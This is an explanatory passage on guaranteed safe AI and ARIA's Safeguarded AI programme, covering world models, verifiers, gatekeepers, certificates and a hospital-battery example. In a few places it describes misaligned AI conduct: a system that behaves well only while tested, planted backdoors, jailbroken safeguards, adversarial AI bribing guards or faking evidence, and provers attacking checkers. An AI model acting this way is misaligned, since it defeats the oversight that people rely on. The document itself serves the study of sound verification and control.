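# Checking AI plans against a formal world model: guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

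## Where the idea came from and the terms it uses

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system may act only once a separate procedure has shown, by proof or by calculation, that the action is safe enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family and described its three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the AI's actions change the world. The safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's own variables, of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether a plan meets the specification according to the world model. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to understand the AI that produced the plan, since the large neural networks behind current AI systems are poorly understood.

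The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea. The idea comes from an older discipline, formal verification, and shares its strength and its main limit.

### What a formal proof shows

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. An engineer describes the system and the property in a language with exact rules, then derives the property from the system's description while software checks every step. The proof covers every input the description allows, unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried.

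In this field, a "correct" program is one that conforms to its specification, according to the newsletter Computer Things, while most people would take the word to mean that the program has no bugs. A correct program can still be too slow to use if its specification omits speed.

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). In the paper *seL4*, its developers reported a machine-checked proof that 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. According to the project's site, this rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows. But the developers assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware assumption means that nobody has tampered with the chip, that it runs within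 its operating conditions, and that it works as the formal model predicts. If the chip overheats, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the kernel will behave as specified.

At a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith asked what it would have meant to prove a missile-warning system correct, and whether such proofs would let people sleep more easily (*The Limits of Correctness*, Smith 1985). He concluded that they would not. According to Ladkin, who disputes this conclusion, Smith reasoned that designers first model their problem and then write the program in the model's terms, so verification ties the program to the model without showing how the model relates to the world. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later wrote, in a column that egdaylight quotes, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Such proofs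 still have value, but they are always relative to a description that somebody has to vouch for by other means.

### Claims about outputs and claims about outcomes

Neural networks are a bad fit for formal verification. A programmer writes code in parts and has a reason for each, whereas training adjusts a network's billions of numbers automatically until the outputs are good, so nobody has a reason for each number. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, argued that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic does not help, because a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers applies to a different system.

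Besides the network's size, another difficulty is that someone must state what the network should do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it may be impossible to formally define correct object detection for a self-driving car, although "the car does not hit anyone" can be formal enough for the whole vehicle.

An earlier hope was to prove something about an AI's goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubted that anyone could design an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more) and prove in advance that it would never stray far from its initial goal. The proofs proposed from 2022 to 2024 are mostly about a system's outputs and their effects rather than its goals.

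One kind of claim about an AI system *f* is an input-output claim, which has the form "for every input *x* in some set, the pair (*x*, *f*(*x*)) has property φ". For example, adversarial robustness at an image *x* means that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ that differs from *x* by less than some small amount. This claim involves only the network and its inputs, so a prover needs only the network.

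An input-outcome claim is about events that follow from the system's outputs. "The controller never orders more than 500 megawatts from this generator" is only about outputs, whereas "No transmission line overheats" also depends on demand, the weather, the other generators and the physics of the lines. Stating the claim about overheating formally requires a second function, the world model *W*, which takes the controller's actions and returns the course of events in the grid. The claim then becomes "the probability that *W*(*f*) contains an overheated line is at most *p*". Without *W*, "overheated" has nothing to refer to, and Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* that this is why any specification of physical safety has to come with a model of the environment.

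Formal verification has so far succeeded mostly in checking outputs such as software. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to explain why a world model might be easier to handle than the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than any good policy for playing it, where a policy is a rule for selecting an action based on the observations so far. They concede that only experience will show where else this holds.

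### The Open Agency Architecture, December 2022

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on the forum LessWrong on 20 December 2022. He has since marked this sketch as largely outdated, but the later proposals keep its basic structure. It separates jobs that a single end-to-end network would do all at once: learning how the world works and what people want from it, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time. His precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans within it. Eric Drexler, whom Dalrymple credits as a forerunner, argued for a similar division of labour in *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler argued that people already separate planning, decision, execution and audit in large tasks such as building a factory, and that merging them into one opaque process would have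 major drawbacks and little benefit.

The plan depended on several assumptions that davidad explicitly called hypotheses. People must be able to train a predictive model that covers enough of the world to end the period of acute AI risk, and to understand it as well as they understand existing science. The model's possible futures must have some features that humans can understand and that make existential safety very likely if all of them are kept near zero. A checking program must be able to bound how a trained policy behaves in the model, and AI may speed up the check but must not be able to change its result. It must also be possible to limit how far ahead the system plans, so that it does not permanently lock in one future.

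When asked in the comments about systems that learn the wrong goals in training, he replied that the check would rule out the resulting bad behaviour, as defined by the formal specification, whatever its cause. He also expected that if one of the hypotheses was false, this would become clear before deployment. That seems right if the checker never finishes or nobody can build the model, but it is less obvious if the model looks adequate and is wrong.

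### Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems, September 2023

*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) took a harder line, as its subtitle indicates. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Steve Omohundro is a researcher at Beneficial AI Research. They reason as computer-security specialists do, by assuming an adversary much cleverer than themselves and asking what it still cannot do. It can bribe or blackmail guards, fake evidence and find every flaw its opponents missed, but it cannot prove a false theorem or break the laws of physics. They conclude that safety should rest on those two limits alone. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he meant proof in the strong sense of making harm physically impossible, not the weak sense of persuading a judge.

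The scheme depends on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, yet Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching, and people need to understand only the specification and the small checker. Evidence that a small trusted program can check without repeating the search is called a certificate. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make the search manageable, partly by splitting proofs into pieces. If a proof of length 2*n* takes about 2²ⁿ attempts to find, two separate halves take about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion.

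For software, Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula's early applications were modest, such as type safety (roughly, that a program does not treat one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to nearly everything a powerful AI might run. They would have AI discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof, while humans would remain responsible for writing the specification, with AI assistance.

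The paper responds to the complaint that nobody can formalise "don't harm humans". It argues that many valuable specifications are easier to formalise, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a good answer for cybersecurity, but it helps little with the harder cases that motivate the paper.

Code without a proof could still run on other machines, so the scheme extends to hardware. "Provably compliant hardware" would include a processor that runs only programs with a valid proof. A "provable contract" applies a similar check to physical actions, using secure hardware inside a drone, a robot or a chip factory to check a formal rule before the machine acts. Other contracts govern how contracts can be changed, for instance by a vote. Such hardware could make an AI expire on a given date, confine it to one place, or stop it when its cryptographic tokens run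 out. The scheme would cover nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that much of this did not exist in 2023. Chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them were already on the market, but there were no proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and no way to bound the error made in treating a lock or a motor as a computation. They mention one real attack on a chip in which a hidden capacitor, charged by a rare instruction, eventually opens a back door. No proof about the chip's logical design would reveal it. A claim that an attack is physically impossible therefore depends on a physical model, and critics doubt that such models can be complete.

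Tegmark and Omohundro think these machines would mostly run ordinary code rather than neural networks. They argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn, since training can adjust every parameter smoothly towards a better result, and that once training is over, ordinary code could run the same algorithm just as fast. An AI might write that code directly, or a second AI might study the trained network and extract its algorithm, automating what researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark's talk included a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic procedure turned what it had learned into Python. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

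The result is neat, but the task has a one-line specification, and it is unclear whether a similar approach would work for translation or driving. *Formal Verification is Overrated* predicts that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If so, some unverified networks would remain in use.

The DNA synthesis machine was the example that drew the most attention. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI for biochemical design should produce only what is provably safe for humans. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objected that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues later listed a narrower version, synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens.

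A machine can refuse every sequence on a list by comparing strings of letters, and the proof concerns its software and its resistance to tampering. Refusing every harmful sequence is a guarantee about outcomes rather than outputs, so the machine would need a model of what DNA does in the human body. The list-based machine is a realistic engineering project, but it offers no protection against unlisted pathogens.

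Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that theirs is the *only* path on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This holds for a completely described machine, but even when a proof exists, it can be far too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that a system might be safe without anyone having written out the proof, but they object that people would then be acting on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

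### ARIA's thesis and the joint paper, 2024

ARIA issued the first version of Dalrymple's programme thesis in February 2024 and launched the programme on 11 April, as The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported. The thesis introduced the word "gatekeeper" for an arrangement that lets an AI's output take effect only after it has passed the verifier. Dalrymple wanted the most advanced AI models to do most of the work. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, with humans auditing every change. Others would search for certificates, and another would be trained until it became a controller that the verifier could check.

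That last step is a real difference from Tegmark and Omohundro, because the controller stays a neural network. The ambition was also more commercial at first, with electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the candidate uses, and the required guarantee was a bound on probability where they had spoken of impossibility. (ARIA has since shifted the emphasis towards cybersecurity.)

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in May 2024, with 17 authors including Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to its acknowledgements, several of them realised at the Bletchley summit on AI safety how similar their agendas were. The paper allows more variation than its predecessors. It gathers their proposals and several others under one definition, grades each component by how much safety it would give, and accepts proven bounds on risk where a full proof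 is not feasible. It traces the three-part design to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

### The case against relying on tests

All four proposals treat testing as a poor guarantee of safety. In a typical evaluation, as Dalrymple describes it, the tester runs a model on a finite set of prompts, estimates how often the answers are unsafe, and approves release if the estimate is below some threshold. A bad result is informative, but a good one shows little about prompts outside the set, and even less once users build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Dalrymple would prefer a statement of the form "for *every* starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I*, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most *p*", which a finite set of trials cannot establish by itself.

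Even without an opponent, it takes a lot of testing to show that a system rarely fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. A car that fails on average once in a million miles would have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same, so the clean run doesn't show with much confidence that the true rate is lower. Inferring a failure rate from the run also assumes that the roads stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

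Testing gives much weaker assurance against an intelligent opponent, who needs to find only one failure, because random testing measures how common failures are. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An attacker who controls training can plant a back door that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. The tested system may itself be the opponent if it can recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. More tests of the same kind would then add almost no evidence about how it behaves outside them.

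An obvious reply is that testing does not require anyone to write down a world model. A car on a real road encounters whatever is there, including things its engineers would have left out of any model. Likewise, the testing library Hypothesis checks stated properties directly against running code, without a full specification. The library's maintainer objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world, and that effort might be better put into asking directly what could go wrong.

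Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can dispute them. Testers assume that deployment will resemble the test, which is just as strong an assumption and usually goes unwritten. This is a fair answer, but writing an assumption down does not make it true, and a test can expose an error that no auditor of the model would have noticed. The model's assumptions are probably easier to defend for a login system, but the test's may well be easier to defend for a robot in a family home, at least while the robot has no reason to behave differently when someone is watching. Dalrymple and colleagues want both approaches, using tests that need few resources now and adding stronger guarantees as they become feasible.

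## How a proposed plan is checked before it is carried out

### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system both in words and mathematically. The verbal definition sets one criterion each for the specification, the verifier and the world model. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all the future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, if feasible, should err towards allowing too many possibilities rather than too few.

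The mathematical version starts with a set of actions, a set of world states and a set of observations. It has four parts:

- A policy π takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A set with one member gives exact odds. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a single probability.
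- A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, for instance the highest probability of an accident that the model allows under that policy.
- A verifier takes the same policy and world model and computes or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's output falls in a permissible set, such as all numbers up to 0.001. The verifier may also return a range, or produce increasingly accurate estimates as it runs.

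The mathematical version includes only the criterion about the verifier. It doesn't require that society accept the threshold or that the world model resemble the world. Every policy would satisfy it under a useless model in which accidents never happen, so people have to judge the other two criteria by other means.

### From a proposed plan to a released one

A gatekeeper applies the definition to each plan that an AI proposes. Before that, people have to agree on the world model and the specification. Experts write both with AI assistance, and Dalrymple also wants groups of stakeholders to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It would be wise to freeze both the model and the specification before the AI proposes anything, since anyone who can edit the model while a plan is waiting can make the plan pass.

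An AI then proposes a plan. It can be any AI, because the definition places no condition on how the plan is produced. The same AI, or a differently trained copy, searches for a proof certificate. If an attempted proof is invalid, the software returns a counterexample or explains the error so that the AI can repair the proof or change the plan. Once the AI submits a certificate, a small program checks it against the agreed world model and specification. Dalrymple wants this program to be formally verified too.

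The plan is carried out only if it has a valid certificate. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Switching the system off instead is often not an option, as with the controller of a moving car.

Under this arrangement, many errors do fairly little harm. If the AI proposes a bad plan, or the search misses a proof that exists, the system refuses the plan and the operator loses some performance. A plan with an unacceptable risk can get through only if there is an error in the world model, the specification, the checker or the equipment that enforces the decision. Older proposals for "boxing" an AI tried to limit the kinds of channel through which it could affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of channels open but require every output to pass the verifier.

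### A worked example: the hospital battery

Suppose an AI schedules a hospital's battery for the coming day. It saves money by running the battery down when electricity is expensive and recharging it when electricity is cheap. The hospital otherwise depends on one supply line, which fails with a probability of 0.0001 in any hour, whatever happened in earlier hours. If the line fails while the battery is full, the battery carries the hospital until engineers have repaired the line. If it fails while the battery is low, there is a blackout. That is the whole world model. The specification allows a blackout probability of at most 0.001 per day. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

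The AI proposes a plan in which the battery is low for five hours. A blackout occurs if the line fails in any of those hours, so the probability of a blackout is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.0005. This is about half the 0.001 that the specification allows, so the gatekeeper releases the plan. It would also release a plan with ten low-battery hours, where the probability is just under 0.001, but it would refuse one with eleven.

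A one-line calculation settles this case. Larger systems need a certificate, and the battery is a convenient place to see how one works. The kind used here is a supermartingale certificate, and Dalrymple lists a version of it among the types his programme might use. It is a function *R* that assigns a number to every situation in the world model and satisfies three conditions:

- *R* is never negative.
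- *R* equals 1 once a blackout has happened.
- From any situation, the average value of *R* an hour later is no higher than its value now.

A gambler's money meets the last condition in a casino, where no bet favours the player.

These conditions are enough to bound the risk. Follow *R* through the day, and stop the clock if there is a blackout. Since *R* never rises on average, its average final value, taken over all the ways the day could go, is at most its starting value. Days with a blackout finish at 1 and all other days finish at 0 or more, so the average final value is also at least the probability of a blackout. Therefore:

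P(blackout) ≤ average final value of *R* ≤ starting value of *R*

For the battery, *R* is 0.0001 times the number of low-battery hours left. Suppose the battery is low now and there are *n* such hours left, including this one. With probability 0.0001 the line fails and *R* jumps to 1. Otherwise *R* drops to 0.0001 × (*n* − 1). The average is

0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.0001 × (*n* − 1),

which is never more than 0.0001 × *n*, the present value. In hours when the battery is full, *R* stays the same. All three conditions hold, so the risk is at most the starting value, which is 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0005.

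The same certificate works if the engineers know only that the failure probability is *at most* 0.0001. The world model then returns a set of distributions, one for each failure probability up to that limit, and the average of *R* must not rise under any of them. The calculation above already covers the worst case, which is a probability of 0.0001.

### How strong the evidence has to be

A verifier can also produce weaker evidence than a proven bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from V0 to V10 by how much safety each would provide. The right-hand column applies their levels to the battery.

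| Level | What the verifier does | For the battery plan |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | No figure for the risk |
| V1–V3 | Runs tests: ad hoc (V1), standardised (V2), or from templates that it fills in at random (V3) | Engineers try the plan on a number of sample days |
| V4–V5 | Uses each test's result to design the next (fuzzing), and at V5 also looks at the system's internal states | A program hunts for days on which the plan does badly |
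| V6 | Estimates probabilities by a method that would cover every case if it ran for ever | The blackout rate in simulated days approaches the model's true rate |
| V7 | Does the same, but looks first where trouble is most likely | The simulation concentrates on low-battery hours |
| V8 | Adds a formula for how much it has left uncovered after a finite time | The simulated rate comes with a margin of error |
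| V9 | Establishes an upper bound on the probability of failure | The supermartingale bound of 0.0005 |
| V10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same bound, since its proof takes one paragraph |

Dalrymple and colleagues count V8, V9 and V10 as strong, and a simulation shows why they exclude V7. In 100,000 simulated days, the five-hour plan would produce about 50 blackouts, which suggests a risk of 0.0005. V7 guarantees only that this estimate would eventually be right if the simulation ran forever, so its current error is unknown. At V8, a formula gives the margin of error, for instance that the risk is below 0.0008 with 99.9 per cent confidence. At V9, the bound is certain relative to the world model. V10 adds little for formal proofs, because people can rely on the small checker instead of reading the proof.

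ARIA nevertheless accepted V7 to V9. At first, this part of its programme was to produce only sound bounds, which V9 requires. Dalrymple later widened it to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, because he wanted to explore approaches that the narrower wording excluded. He was unsure whether AI could find proofs for such complicated systems, and he thought exact reasoning about them might take too much computation.

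He added a condition to V7 that the method must actively search for the worst case. This matters when the AI that produced the policy may be untrustworthy, because a policy that misbehaves in one rare situation would look fine on almost every simulated day. A guarantee that the simulation will eventually find the problem is little help to a hospital that needs a schedule by midnight.

Dalrymple also allowed a record of a random simulation to serve as a kind of certificate. The checker confirms that each step followed the algorithm and that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source. If an AI could choose its own random numbers, it could run the simulation many times and submit the most favorable result.

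### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, as the battery example helps to show. Each hour the line either fails or holds, so a day has 2²⁴ possible patterns of failure, about 17 million. The claim that blackouts are rare is about all of these patterns together. The certificate replaces it with 24 smaller claims, one for each hour, and the checker can settle each by comparing two numbers.

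Finding *R* is also easy for one battery. A program can start at the end of the day and work backwards, calculating the remaining risk in every state. But the time this takes is proportional to the number of states. If fifty hospitals each have a battery with 100 levels of charge, there are 100⁵⁰ joint states, far too many for any computer to list.

The prover then has to guess a formula, and one good guess is the sum of the fifty separate functions. If none of them rises on average, neither does their sum, so the checker needs only 50 × 24 = 1,200 comparisons to show that the probability of a blackout anywhere is at most 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025. If the hospitals can draw on each other's batteries, the risk no longer divides neatly by hospital, and there is no general method for finding the right formula. The proposals give this work to an untrusted AI, since a wrong guess only wastes time.

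### Proving a controller safe or checking each action

A fixed list of hours is a simple policy. A neural network that reacts to prices and weather during the day might save more money, but its safety is harder to establish. Static verification means proving once, before deployment, that the network meets the specification whatever it observes. The proof may have to cover exponentially many cases. Dalrymple therefore also considers building a fast verifier, often called a shield, into the system to check each action as it comes up.

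For the battery, a shield could start the day with an allowance of ten low-battery hours and count them down. It must also leave enough time to recharge. Suppose recharging takes two hours, during which the battery still counts as low. If the controller has used eight hours and its next action would use a ninth without recharging, the shield must block that action, because recharging afterwards would bring the total to eleven. Recharging immediately would bring it to exactly ten. The shield therefore permits an action only if the backup, here an immediate recharge, could still finish within the allowance afterwards.

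Now let *R* be 0.0001 times the remaining allowance. The earlier argument shows that the probability of a blackout is at most 0.001, whatever the network does. The network does not appear in the proof, so the hospital could install a newer network without redoing the proof.

This is a big advantage, but shields have drawbacks. The proven bound is the full 0.001, whereas the fixed plan had a bound of 0.0005. A static proof leaves nothing to compute during operation, but a shield must finish its check before each action is due. That is easy with an hour to spare and much harder for equipment that has to react within milliseconds. Nobody knows in advance how often the shield will overrule the network, so the savings may be smaller than hoped.

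Dalrymple suggests using the verifier during training too. Preventing the network from trying actions that the verifier would reject makes training more efficient, and presumably leaves fewer actions for the shield to overrule later. For static verification, he suggests also training the network on situations in which a proof attempt failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues count both approaches as guaranteed safe AI. To make verification easier, they also propose approving a policy for only a limited period. After that, the policy must pass verification again, or the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The daily battery schedule is an example of this.

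Small daily risks add up, though. A hospital that used its whole allowance every day would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one blackout in a year, and one that used the five-hour plan every day would have about a 17 per cent chance. If the hospital's managers care about the risk over a year, they should set a yearly limit and divide it among the days.

### What AI could prove by late 2026

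A gatekeeper is useful only if AI can find the certificates. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported success rates for "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. The rates, which are now out of date, were 82 per cent in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language widely used for formal mathematics.

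In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Working largely autonomously for 11 days, it wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that a system from the company Axiom proved another enormous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Such work no longer requires a specialist team. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own results.

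The software results are closer to what a gatekeeper needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct.

These libraries already had fuzzing tests, which run a program on varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the researchers automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and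 prepared fixes for them. On the levels above, the project moved these libraries from about V4 or V5 to V9 for the same property.

Google DeepMind's system for verifying Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has almost the same structure as a gatekeeper. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes specifications under human guidance and a team of other agents that search for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, confirms it against the approved specification.

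The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor executes its instructions. This description serves as the world model. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

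Proof search, which looked like a serious obstacle in 2024, now works on a very large scale for mathematics and software. But people can still prove the wrong statement. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that error because they couldn't prove the statement. An error that makes a statement true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds.

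OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Lean code accompanies 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Axiom's statement about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had checked all the important ones.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the same change in commercial verification, where the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. For a gatekeeper, this means more of the remaining work falls on the people who agree on the world model and the specification.

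Checking has practical limits. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof of this size is still far easier to check than to find, but few people have the equipment to check it. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a kind of error that can let a false statement pass as proved.

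Buzzard ran Claude's code inside a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) because the code could in theory delete his files. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that the prover could be a specialised AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and knows little about the outside world. Claude is a general-purpose model that knows a great deal about the world, so a gatekeeper that uses such a model as its prover should treat the submitted proofs as possible attacks on the checker.

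### Neural controllers in continuous environments

A processor follows exact rules and has a finite number of states, but a real battery's charge and temperature and the hospital's demand for power all vary continuously, so a certificate has to meet its conditions at infinitely many points. If a neural network is in control, the conditions also involve the network's response at each of those points. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, wrote in the revised thesis of May 2026 that finding a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable.

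She considers neural certificates a promising alternative. An AI trains a second network to serve as *R* instead of looking for a formula. The idea generalises Lyapunov functions, which engineers have long used to show that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function resembles the energy of a swinging pendulum, which friction reduces until the pendulum hangs still. Nobody can write down such a function by hand for a complicated system, but training one may be feasible.

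Training can make the conditions hold at many sample points, and the checker must then show that they hold everywhere in between. One common method divides the range of possible states into small boxes and calculates guaranteed limits on the network's output within each box. If the limits are too loose to show whether the conditions hold, the checker splits the box and recalculates. If it finds a point that violates a condition, that point goes into the training data.

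The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, three variables need 1,000 boxes and twenty need 10²⁰. Ammann expects neural certificates to take far less computation to check than to find, which is probably right, but the check can still be infeasible. Better AI provers may help by finding certificates that split into independent parts, like the sum for the fifty hospitals, though many physical systems may not split this way.

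Computer rounding also remains a problem. Dalrymple listed as a stretch goal a tool that would turn a verified network into a program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the function in the proof.

A shield avoids most of these difficulties because its proof does not involve the network. Its designers still have to calculate, over a continuous range of states, which ones the backup can recover from in time. But this calculation involves only the physical system and the backup, which can be as simple as an order to recharge. A shield therefore looks much more achievable than a proof about the network for a controller like the hospital's, which has plenty of time between actions.

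## What the world model and the safety specification contain

### Known odds and unknown odds

For each state and action, a world model returns a set of probability distributions over what follows.

For the hospital battery, a state records the battery's charge and whether the supply line is working. If the engineers trust their figures for the line, the set contains only one probability distribution, as in ordinary probability. It gives the line a probability of 0.0001 of failing in the next hour and 0.9999 of holding.

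Suppose the line runs through an old transformer that nobody has inspected. The hourly failure probability is 0.0001 if the transformer is sound and 0.0005 if it is cracked. The plan with five low-battery hours then has a blackout probability of about 0.0005 with a sound transformer and 0.0025 with a cracked one. An engineer who puts the chance of a crack at 10 per cent can take the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.0007. This is within the limit of 0.001, so the gatekeeper releases the plan.

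An engineer with no basis for the 10 per cent figure can instead include both distributions in the set. This expresses Knightian uncertainty, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe under each distribution. The plan is unsafe if the transformer is cracked, so the gatekeeper rejects it. The verdict therefore depends on whether the engineer assigns a probability to the crack, even though both engineers have the same evidence.

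Dalrymple argues that many spaces of possibilities have no natural way to treat every possibility as equally likely, even for an engineer who knows nothing about them. Suppose the engineers know only that a repair takes between one and four hours. The chance of finishing within two hours is one in three if every repair *time* is equally likely, but two in three if every repair *speed* is equally likely, from a quarter of a repair per hour to a whole one. Using a set of distributions avoids this arbitrary choice, but it means refusing more plans.

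### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from W0 to W5, by how much safety each would give if it worked.

At W0 there is no world model, which takes no extra work but provides no guarantee. For example, a controller trained on data from two mild winters may depend on winters being mild, even though nobody has written that assumption down.

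W1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Building it requires only data and computing power, and a verifier can use it to calculate risks. But nobody can inspect it to find its built-in assumptions, and many machine-learning methods give wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

At W2, a machine-learning system generates many candidate causal models, which state what influences what and with what probability. People test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to certain models that scientists have proposed. A guarantee then takes several models into account, weighted by the evidence for each. Calculating these weights exactly is usually infeasible, so the system must approximate them. The test also covers only the models that someone thought to check.

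W3 requires human experts to audit the causal models in full, whether people or AI wrote them. The guarantee is then about as good as the experts' understanding of their field, and the main resource needed is their time.

W4 requires a proof that the world model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. W5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

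W5 is the highest level, but very few claims can be proved at that level. Nobody can prove at W5 that the hospital keeps its power, because in some possible world a flood reaches the battery room. The provable claims are mostly about a program's inputs and outputs, such as the claim that it always returns a sorted list.

Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at W4 or W5. This seems to conflict with their definitions, since writing a model by hand doesn't prove that it follows from physics. W3 seems to fit most of these models better.

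ARIA's 2024 thesis aimed for W2 to W4. One system can also combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The guarantee is then presumably only as good as the weakest part of the model that the specification depends on. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that the physics-based level may be feasible for hardware components, including tamper-proof ones.

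### Sound abstraction and the laws of physics

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows every behaviour the detailed system can show. For example, a detailed battery model might track the exact charge, from 0 to 100 units, while a simplified one records only whether the charge is low (below 30), middle (30 to just under 70) or full (70 or more).

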